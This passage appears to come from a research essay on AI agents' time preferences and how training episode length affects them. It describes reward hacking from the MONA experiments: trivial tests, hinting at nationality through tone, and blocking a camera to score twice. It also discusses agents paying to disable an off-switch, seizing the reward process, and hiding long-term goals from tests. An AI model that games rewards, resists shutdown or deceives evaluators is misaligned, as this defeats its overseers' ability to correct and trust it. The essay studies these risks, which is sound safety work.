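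The two agents differ far more over dangers near the end of the episode. An agent with γ = 0.999 would pay up to 368v to avert a total loss that begins in step 1,000. An agent whose episode lasts 1,000 steps would pay at most v to avert the same loss, and nothing if it began one step later. The episode still limits the payment when rewards grow, because a finite number of finite rewards has a finite sum. If v grows by 2% per step, there is no limit to what an agent with γ = 0.99 would pay, whereas an episode of 100 steps limits the payment to about 320v. Over 1,000 steps, the same growth raises the limit to about 20 billion v.

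The agent's willingness to pay falls almost to zero as the episode nears its end. It would pay 37v for permanent protection with 100 steps left, 11v with 50 left, 0.5v with 10 left, and 0.01v just before the last step. The exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 would pay 50v at any time. If the same agent began a new 100-step episode and treated it as its whole future, it would pay 37v again. An overseer who tested the agent only near the end of its episodes would badly underestimate what it would pay at the start of one.

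### What training can respond to

These figures assume that the agent has come to care only about what happens before the boundary. The gold-coin example showed that training does not directly push it to do so. Whether training pushes the agent to look past the boundary depends on where the boundary actually is.

Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the span of consequences to which training updates are sensitive, and "intuitive episode" for the unit that developers find natural. Developers often give the reward and reset the environment at the end of the intuitive episode. The two are then likely to coincide, but someone still has to check that they do.

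His test case is an agent that each day either defects, taking 1 unit of reward for itself, or cooperates, giving 10 units to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces defection, even though cooperating every day would earn far more over the whole of training, because it credits each day's action with that day's reward. If yesterday's agent cooperated, today's agent ends the day with 10 units if it cooperates and 11 if it defects. If yesterday's agent defected, the totals are 0 and 1. Defection earns one unit more in either case, and the 10 units from cooperating arrive a day later, so they are credited to the next day's action.

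A language model's training episode can extend beyond the single next-token prediction that a developer might naturally treat as a complete episode. As Carlsmith understands it, the usual architecture means that training a model only to predict the next token also puts direct pressure on it to spend some of its computation on predicting later tokens.

An agent can have an incentive to influence later episodes only if something it changes lasts beyond the current one. A chessboard is reset for each game, so nothing an agent does to it carries over. Readers of a news site, however, return the next day with tastes the site has given them. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post on how AI systems could come to care about later episodes, gives the example of a language model whose results determine which documents it sees next in training. Such a model could improve its overall score by doing badly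 at first to receive easier documents later. But training doesn't push the model to do this as long as it credits actions only with rewards from the same episode.

### When a second selection process reveals the incentive

In 2020 researchers tested how easily that condition fails. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner that can detect the incentive at all should have no trouble acting on it. In one of them an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

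| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a unit and lowers the next step's reward by a full unit. The researchers trained the agent with γ = 0, so it should have ignored the later loss and defected, as they wanted it to in this test. Agents that learned by policy gradients alone almost always defected.

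Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. Every T steps, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, and all the learners' settings change slightly at random. The rewards and the γ of 0 stayed the same, but many of the agents now cooperated. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and cooperation was most common in large populations with a small T. In Carlsmith's terms, selection between learners had made the incentivized episode longer than a single step.

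With a long interval T, selection depends on rewards over more steps than the learner considers, but agents also learned to cooperate at T = 1, so this can't be the whole explanation. A lone defector among cooperators receives a reward of ½ on its first step and is copied. After that it receives −½, the lowest reward in the group, and becomes a candidate for replacement. Selection therefore favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so has a higher reward. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that lacked this second mechanism, the agents cooperated only when T was above 1.

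The correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning at γ = 0 estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that came with it. A long stretch of cooperation brings a reward of 0 per step and a long stretch of defection brings −½, so each action's average includes the effect of the action before it. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This result required a particular starting point, including an artificial memory of having defected and done badly. Without that starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

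Another unit test showed the same effect of population-based training outside reinforcement learning. A program had to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so zero was the best guess for each. A guess above 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other at the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often gave up accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict.

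Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where a program predicted which articles users would click. By design, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With selection among 20 programs every ten steps, predictions improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The additional change appeared only in programs with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

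Their remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of its investment goes to the next learner. This brought cooperation in the unit tests down to near its original level, although it still occurred up to 20% of the time with 10 learners and T = 1. The remedy did not work on the news site.

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable parameter, so these experiments show only that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Carlsmith notes that an outer loop may exert much weaker pressure than the gradient updates inside it. *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers who tune a training setup and keep what performs best are running an informal outer loop, and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter. What they select on seems important, because if a company compares several versions of an agent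 on month-long projects and keeps the best, that choice depends on consequences a month away, even if every gradient update came from a ten-minute episode.

### Rewards that contain a judgement about the future

Long-run consequences can also enter training through the reward itself, as they do when evaluators immediately reward an assistant for advice they expect to work out well. In a similar example from Carlsmith, a company rewards a model for actions that look likely to increase long-term profit. If the grader is good enough, the policy with the highest reward might be to actually pursue that profit. *Non-myopia stories* describes a programmer who scores new software features by guessing how many users they will attract. A model that learned to choose features using the same forecast would score well in every episode while planning for outcomes that come after the episode ends.

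This can completely undo the one-unit agent's γ of 0. Rewarded only for its next step, the agent would give up at most 0.01v to remove the 1% hazard. Suppose an overseer adds up the agent's reward over the next 1,000 steps and immediately credits each action with the change it makes to that total. Giving up 500v for permanent protection then lowers the agent's present reward by 500v but earns it 901v in credit, so the agent makes the trade. The overseer's horizon has replaced the one in the training code, but the overseer's opinion of the trade now matters too. If the protection consists of disabling the off-switch, an overseer who understands this can refuse the credit.

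### MONA: optimising one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind made a training method out of this arrangement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent follows a plan over several steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Such a plan resembles an investment in survival, since the agent sets something up now and benefits later. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training favours the action with the highest sum of two quantities:

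immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the action, which is equivalent to γ = 0. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way gains from influencing the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning gains from influencing all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

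The MONA paper compares ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it scored poorly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

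In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The correct decisions always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could earn more reward by hinting at the nationality in its rewrite. The model trained in the ordinary way did this through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the application sharply reduced this model's performance but not that of the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

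The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, while shorter ones made it more dependent on good approval. When approval was very noisy, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to complete the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without any hacking.

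This setting with several steps, M-step myopia, is another form of the episode cut-off, but rewards beyond the cut-off still affect the agent's present step indirectly, because they influence its later steps, which training also shapes. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In a counterexample from the same work, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

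The experiments with language models had only two steps per episode, and their results may depend on details of the grading. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, what stops a MONA agent from writing trivial tests, which are correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that the method doesn't reward them more than better tests and that the model didn't tend to write them at first. He thought the grader probably also scored thorough tests slightly higher. The team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

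### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if approval reflects what the overseer can foresee. In one experiment with the loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of a model made from the agent's summary. The frozen copy did not learn, so the agent could not coordinate with its own later training. The agent still learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and this influenced the frozen model's decisions.

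Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive method has the overseer judge how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. At the other end, the overseer lets the whole plan play out and approves according to the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market lies in between, and it might fail in the same way as the frozen model because traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why.

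Filan raised a related objection from Richard Ngo, that an overseer can approve of a plan because its imagined outcome looks good, even if the agent would reach that outcome by deception. Lindner agreed that the best policy under MONA might still be a multi-step hack like this, but he thinks training is unlikely to find it because the early steps usually look odd or useless to a person. Filan answered that the danger comes from overseers who foresee the high reward but not how the agent would get it, because they would reinforce the plan. Overseers who cannot foresee the reward won't approve of the plan, and those who understand the method will object. Lindner accepted this but could think of few realistic cases apart from prediction markets.

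*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the grid environment's ideal overseer with simple learned ones. In the data released with the original work, neural-network agents under ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. Agents trained with MONA never did this and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no hacking, but only 11.9% of episodes went as intended. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to hack. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It shows only that a simple learned overseer did not teach the task in such brief training.

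### The cost of not looking ahead

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Leading players first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. How much performance this limit loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy for the full task. If approval equals the expected return under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation.

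Lindner expects MONA to reach well beyond human level in some fields, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would not have thought of. Filan doubted that Move 37 shows much of a limit, since commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but at the time of the interview neither knew of anyone who had tried it.

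Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They judged that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that MONA was not yet worth the lost performance. Developers who want more performance have a reason to lengthen the optimisation horizon instead. By the episode formula, an agent that takes the episode as its horizon would pay 37v to remove a 1% hazard when the episode lasts 100 steps, and 901v when it lasts 1,000.

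## Whether training on longer tasks removes discounting

The rise in payment from 37v to 901v depends on the assumption that an agent trained on longer episodes cares about a longer stretch of time. Yang and colleagues report that γ is nearly always 1 already, so longer tasks only move the end of the episode. How this affects the agent's learned time preference is uncertain.

Training on longer tasks could affect an agent in at least three ways. The agent may care about the future only as far ahead as its training episodes last, so that one trained on month-long tasks cares about roughly the next month. Its time horizon may instead grow with episode length up to some point, after which it cares about the future without any time limit. Or the training may change only the agent's ability, so that it can complete longer tasks but cares about the same outcomes as before. The table shows what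 each possibility would mean for an agent that initially cares about the next 100 steps and can buy permanent protection from the 1% hazard.

| Effect of longer episodes | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern tracks the episode | 37v | 901v | 9,901v |
| Concern tips over between 100 and 1,000 steps | 37v | no limit | no limit |
| Only ability changes | 37v | 37v | 37v |

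An agent whose concern tracks episode length would pay nothing to reduce a danger that begins at step 5,000 if it was trained on 1,000-step episodes, and up to 5,001v if it was trained on 10,000-step episodes. Only tipping removes the limit. With tracking, the agent would still pay nothing to reduce dangers that begin late enough, because every training run is finite.

The bottom row looks reassuring only because the agent's concern didn't extend far into the future to begin with. A language model may have picked up a longer-term concern from the human writing it learned from before reinforcement learning. If so, training that changed only its ability would make it better at acting on that concern.

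### Training on month-long episodes

Carlsmith considers an agent trained on episodes that last a calendar month. The updates respond to consequences up to a month after an action, so training directly penalises an agent that ignores them. But whether episodes last five minutes or a month, no training process on Earth can penalise a model for not caring about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because no update can depend on what happens there.

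Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes make a beyond-episode goal somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason depends on how a trained network pursues goals. If it had a general-purpose system for achieving goals, training could give that system a long-term goal and it would immediately pursue it. If goal-directed behaviour is messier than that, the agent would also need many supporting habits to pursue a long-term goal, such as paying attention to distant consequences and predicting them well. An agent trained on month-long episodes would already have many of these habits. More speculatively, he adds that it might also spend more time thinking about things beyond the episode and could develop goals about them.

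This argument makes tipping easier to imagine, but an agent that cares only about the next month would need the same habits. Project managers, for example, get used to thinking about the delivery date, and many lose interest in the project soon after it.

Carlsmith also reports a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to conclude "whatever, I'll just optimize over the indefinite future". He says he isn't sure how to justify this. He sets aside the possibility that longer episodes make a model more goal-directed or more aware of its situation, because his analysis already assumes the model is both.

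An agent can cause trouble even if it cares about nothing beyond its training episode. Carlsmith points out that an agent that wants only reward within a month-long episode would have a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process, if the attempt would bring it reward within that month. Almost no such attempt would succeed quickly enough to be useful to an agent with a five-minute horizon.

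### Whether a goal without a time limit is simpler

If training favours goals that are simple for a network to represent, it might produce "collect gold coins" rather than "collect gold coins within the next ten minutes" when both earn the same reward, because the first has a shorter description. Carlsmith considers simplicity as a possible justification for his intuition, crediting a discussion with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He doubts that this justification works, because "five minutes" does not seem meaningfully simpler than "a month".

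His doubt is about the effect of episode length. Dropping the limit saves about as much description after training on five-minute episodes as after training on month-long ones. Simplicity may therefore be a reason to expect goals without a time limit, but it is little reason to expect more of them as tasks get longer. Expressing the limit as a number of steps makes only a small difference, since 100 takes seven digits in binary and a million takes twenty.

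An agent that has learned to weigh all steps within an episode equally might continue to do so after the episode ends, especially if its actions have effects that last into the next one. If an agent trained with γ = 0.99 extended its rule in the same way, it would still have a ceiling of 99v, but with γ = 1 there would be no ceiling. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, which makes this kind of generalisation more worrying, though it could happen after training on episodes of any length.

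The main reply is that training penalises any sacrifice of reward within the episode for a later gain. If an agent with a goal that has no time limit gives up coins now to get more next year, its return falls and the updates make that behaviour less likely. Carlsmith makes an exception for training-gaming, where a model aims for high reward during training as a means to some later end. Such a model would not make the sacrifice, so it would not be penalised.

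Training can apply this penalty only when the two goals lead to different behaviour, which happens less often in longer episodes. Suppose permanent protection from the 1% hazard costs 50v, and an agent whose goal has no time limit buys it at the start of every episode. In a 100-step episode the protection is worth only 37v, so the agent loses 13v and training discourages the purchase. In a 1,000-step episode the agent gains 851v. An agent that cares only about the episode would also buy the protection, and training reinforces the purchase in both agents. Buying would lose reward only if an agent waited until the last 119 steps, and the agent with no time limit has already bought protection by then. Longer episodes may therefore leave an unlimited goal in place because training has fewer opportunities to correct it, even though they don't push the agent toward such a goal.

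There is little evidence on how often goals without a time limit arise. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* writes that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown a system looking beyond its episode unless its training involved meta-learning, in which an outer process shapes how the system learns. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues mostly fit this pattern, since their agents reliably cooperated only when ordinary training was combined with selection between learners. The lack of other examples is weak evidence, though, because few researchers have looked for them in systems that can plan far ahead.

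### Long tasks do not always mean long episodes

A developer who wants an agent to maximise a company's profit over a year cannot easily train it on year-long episodes because, as Carlsmith notes, there isn't enough time to run many of them. He expects this problem to push developers toward other designs, such as agents built from trained language models, where no training update depends directly on whether the whole system achieves its long-term goal.

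Developers can also keep episodes short and base the reward on an evaluator's forecast of later outcomes. The agent might then care about outcomes as far ahead as the evaluator forecasts. Carlsmith thinks this could make the agent's goals harder to control than training on long episodes would. An evaluator may see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but not whether it will also harm outsiders. A reward based on the actual outcome could distinguish success with such harm from success without it, while a reward based on the forecast may reinforce several different long-term goals, including some that nobody wanted.

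*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes how training shifts from a single score at the end to credit for individual steps as tasks get longer. An agent can therefore spend hours on a task while many of its training updates depend on what happened within a few minutes. If how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes tracks the time span its updates reflect, training on longer tasks might extend it by much less than the length of the tasks suggests.

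### Agents that stop too early

Experiments on task length have so far measured what agents can do. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The agents were copies of Gemma 3 12B, a language model, and the tasks came from WebArena, a set of simulated websites including a shop and a discussion forum. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise, and the model learned to imitate its own successful attempts. During testing, each agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks needed only about six.

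The agent with the five-step limit learned quickly at first, but its performance declined with further training. It often stopped before finishing the task, even with plenty of steps left. The agent with the 20-step limit learned slowly because it was hard to tell which of its many actions had led to success. Early in training, it tended to associate reward with aimless actions such as going back a page or trying random links.

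Shen and colleagues then started with a low limit and raised it during training. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed after training on larger sets of synthetic tasks. WebVoyager tests agents on real websites.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

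On WebVoyager, an agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps did worse than one given no further training. With a fixed limit of 10 steps, the agent took fewer steps as training went on. When the limit rose during training, the agent first shortened its attempts and later lengthened them, searching and backtracking more often.

Habit explains the behaviour of the agent with the five-step limit better than impatience does, although the agent looks impatient and so seems to support tracking. In training, it had seen only successes of five steps or fewer. The only reward is for success, so an agent with any γ above zero would do better to continue if it knew that the task was incomplete. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes the same mechanism in language models that reason at length. If only responses that end within the training limit can earn a reward, models learn to end their responses near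 that limit, even when they have more room at test time.

The same pattern appears in training without rewards. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, taught an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer's command line by imitating recordings of a stronger model's work. They cut the recordings off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The model trained on the shortest recordings tended to give up too early. The model trained with the 12,000-token cut-off solved 29 of the test tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 24 for the shortest cut-off and 26 for the longest. Its successful attempts took 10.8 turns on average, compared with 12.7 for the model trained on the longest recordings. Dang and colleagues interpret the extra turns as a sign of excessive persistence.

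This training had no reward, return or discount factor γ, so nothing in it weighed later outcomes against earlier ones. The cut-off still determined how long the model kept working. We can therefore infer little about an agent's time preference from how long it persists at a task.

### From short tasks to longer ones

If developers had to train an agent on long episodes for it to handle long tasks, its ability and its concern for later outcomes might increase together. Several experiments suggest that training on shorter episodes can be enough. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school maths problems into chains where each problem needed the previous answer. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for the final answer, and trained it first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table shows its accuracy on chains of different lengths,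 including three lengths not used in training.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems only | Trained on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

The improvement carried over to chains of six to eight problems, but the model still failed on more than 96% of them. Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 57% of chains of three, but it solved only 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of earlier results. These skills also helped on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, where the model's score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%.

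They also show why developers would avoid starting with long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of 10-step tasks but only 0.003% of 100-step tasks, so on the longer tasks it almost never receives a reward to learn from. In their simplified model, the number of attempts needed for each update grows exponentially with task length if training starts at full length, but only linearly if the length increases in stages. *KLong* (2026) likewise extends the time limit in stages when training an agent for very long tasks.

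Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of length by building tasks with the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. The tasks included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Greater length alone made training unstable. Reducing the number of steps made it more stable, and models trained this way did better on longer versions of the tasks. According to the paper's summary, letting the agent use actions that bundle several steps and dividing the overall goal into subgoals both worked well.

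*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how far such generalisation extends by defining a "reach", which is 1 for an agent that has learned nothing useful beyond its training distance. If the agent generalises to one in ten of the more distant goals, its reach is only 1.125, but at one in two it becomes infinite. These values fit the formula (1 − η)/(1 − 2η), where η is the degree of generalisation. A gradual improvement can therefore produce a sudden jump, as in the tipping hypothesis, though here the jump is in the goals the agent can reach. By a rough comparison, the model trained by Motwani and colleagues is far below the one-in-two threshold, since its accuracy on chains of eight is about 12% of its accuracy on chains of four.

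*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) found that models trained to find shortest paths did well on new maps but consistently failed on longer routes. More computation at test time improved their performance but did not fix this failure.

An apparent limit on task length may also come from what the model is shown rather than from its planning. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data-processing tasks with four steps. When it could see the contents of every table produced so far, it completed all 20 of the four-step tasks, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with sixteen. When it could see only the contents of the tables needed for the next step, the same model completed 20 of 20 with eight steps and 18 of 20 with sixteen. The shorter display also hinted at which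 table mattered, so Nie and colleagues do not attribute the whole improvement to removing clutter.

These results suggest that developers can extend an agent's ability well beyond the length of its training episodes in some settings but hardly at all in others. Where they can, an agent that cares only about a period as long as its training episodes might still complete longer tasks. This would help developers who want capable agents that do not put resources into their own survival, but none of these experiments tested whether it happens.

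### METR's task-length horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above that.

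A 16-hour horizon measures how long the task would take a human worker, and the model may need much more or much less time. It therefore does not show that the model cares about the next 16 hours. The test also does not offer a choice between an earlier reward and a later one. Suppose an agent's only reward comes after 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the agent gives that reward very little weight, but it will still do the work if the steps carry no penalty and it has no better use for them. An agent with γ = 1 would get the same score. The score also cannot reflect any concern for what happens after the task ends.

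The score also reflects the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* observes that success on long tasks increasingly depends on this software, which keeps track of the work and recovers from errors, and that the software's contribution is hard to separate from the model's.

METR's figures do matter for what an agent could do about a distant danger. A model that fails at tasks longer than a few minutes cannot carry out a protective plan that takes a day, however much it would gain. As task-length horizons grow, models can carry out more such plans, and any remaining restraint has to come from what the agent wants or what its operators allow.

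### The missing before-and-after experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured a model's time preference before and after training on longer tasks, so the three hypotheses remain untested. Carlsmith calls for researchers to replace speculation with data on how models trained to seek reward generalise.

The closest experiments change something other than task length. Ayoub and colleagues compared models trained with and without a discount, but measured the length and accuracy of the models' answers. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) alters a model's internal activity while it answers, using a direction derived from short-term and long-term answers to other questions. This steering also changes the model's advice on whether a user should take a sum of money now or a larger one later, tested with 768 combinations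 of amounts and delays. The result suggests that researchers can shift a model's advice on these choices without training it on longer tasks. It doesn't show what such training would do, and the model's advice to a user may differ from what it would choose for itself.

A direct test could train several copies of one model on tasks that differ only in length, as Kim and colleagues did. Before and after training, each copy would choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, with some delays extending past the end of its training episodes. If concern extends only as far as the training episode, the weight on late rewards should drop at a different delay for each copy. If training on long enough tasks makes concern extend past the episode, the drop should disappear in the copies trained on the longest tasks. If training changes only ability, all the copies should choose as they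 did before. Getting the late reward would have to require no extra planning, because otherwise a more able copy would seem more patient.

The result could be misleading if a model with a beyond-episode goal hid it by choosing as its developers would like. Carlsmith suggests "honest tests", in which a model does best by revealing its true goals, though he notes that it may be hard to convince the model that the offer is real. The result could also be misleading if the model's time preference is too unstable to measure. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show the expected pattern of choosing the later sum more often when it was larger or came sooner. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model kept the same preference when the order of the options was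 swapped but did not reason coherently about time when given a deadline. If models like these chose differently after training, the difference could be noise.

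## What time preferences have been measured in language models

Any before-and-after comparison needs a way to measure a model's time preference. The usual method comes from psychology and economics, and consists of repeated choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Suppose someone prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a year, but would rather wait for $1,300. If they switch at $1,200, that is their indifference point, and a dollar in a year's time is worth about 83 cents to them today. Other delays give other weights, and the researcher looks for the curve that fits them best. If the curve is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), one indifference point is enough to calculate k:

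k = (later sum/sooner sum − 1)/delay

In the example, k is 0.2 per year, and a higher k means less patience. Language models can answer the same questions, but their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

### GPT-4o and the hyperbola

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 immediately and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they used the model's choices to estimate the later sum it valued as much as $1,000 now, and from this calculated the weight it gave to delayed money. They then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbola to these weights. The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, but the exponential curve fitted them poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models put considerable weight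 on the future.

The shape of the curve alone does not support that inference, because a hyperbola with a k of 1 per month leaves less than 2% of the weight after five years. The trend with size also covers only the models whose answers formed a consistent curve.

Data on delays of up to five years also cannot show whether there is a limit to what a model would pay for permanent safety. The hyperbola 1/(1 + 0.02t), with t in months, implies no limit. Over 60 months, it stays within three percentage points of a slightly steeper curve, 1/(1 + t/124)², which implies a limit of about 124 months' income.

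Some of the apparent discounting may come from the diminishing value of additional money rather than from the delay. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value models put on various goods often follows the logarithm of the quantity, so each further unit adds less. If the same is true of money, $30,000 is worth much less to a model than 30 times as much as $1,000 even without a delay, and a model that chooses $1,000 now over $30,000 later may be more patient than it looks.

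### Are models more patient than people?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices that psychologists had used to compare patients addicted to heroin with other people. Its delays are in days, so k is per day. The table shows what each k implies for later rewards. The last column uses the exponential curve that matches the hyperbola at 160 days, one of the questionnaire's longer delays.

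| Respondent | k per day | Weight at one year | Weight at ten years | Weight at ten years, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 63% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 52% | 10% | 0.05% |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 17% | 2% | practically nil |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 10% | 1% | practically nil |

Three models have the same k because the scoring method picks k from a short list. By this measure, the models are five to eight times as patient as the control group. The ten-year weights are extrapolations and depend heavily on the choice of curve. If Qwen3-4B followed the exponential curve, it would give up at most about 475 days' reward for permanent safety, but under the hyperbola there would be no limit to what it would give up.

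For the two Qwen models, Rios-Sialer and colleagues then kept the sooner sum and the delay in each question fixed and searched for the exact later sum, up to 20 times the sooner sum, at which the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, seven times its questionnaire value and higher than the control group's. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on only 8 of the 27 questions, and the median k for those was 0.057, about 36 times its questionnaire value. At least for these two models, the finding that they are more patient than people depends on the method.

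When the models reasoned before answering, the number of questions with a switching point fell from 26 to 10 for Qwen3-4B and rose from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B often chose the immediate sum whatever the alternative. For example, it took $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it gave possible inflation during the week as a reason not to wait.

The researchers also had the models answer as a heroin user in treatment. On the questionnaire without reasoning, k was about 1.6 times as high in this role for both models, a somewhat smaller difference than between the two human groups. But with reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 questions and wrote that waiting might help its recovery. It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today, saying the delay might help with impulse control.

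The written reasoning does not reliably predict the choice. In the same role, Qwen3-4B chose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. Its reasoning favored taking the $47 in almost identical words whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it chose the $47 over $924 and the later sum when that was $925.

### Choices with a deadline

In a second experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Each model received 960 prompts, most of which told it to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

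| Stated period | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |

In about half of cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose an option that could not pay out in time. It mostly picked whichever option came first. With a two-year period, swapping the order of the options changed its answer every time.

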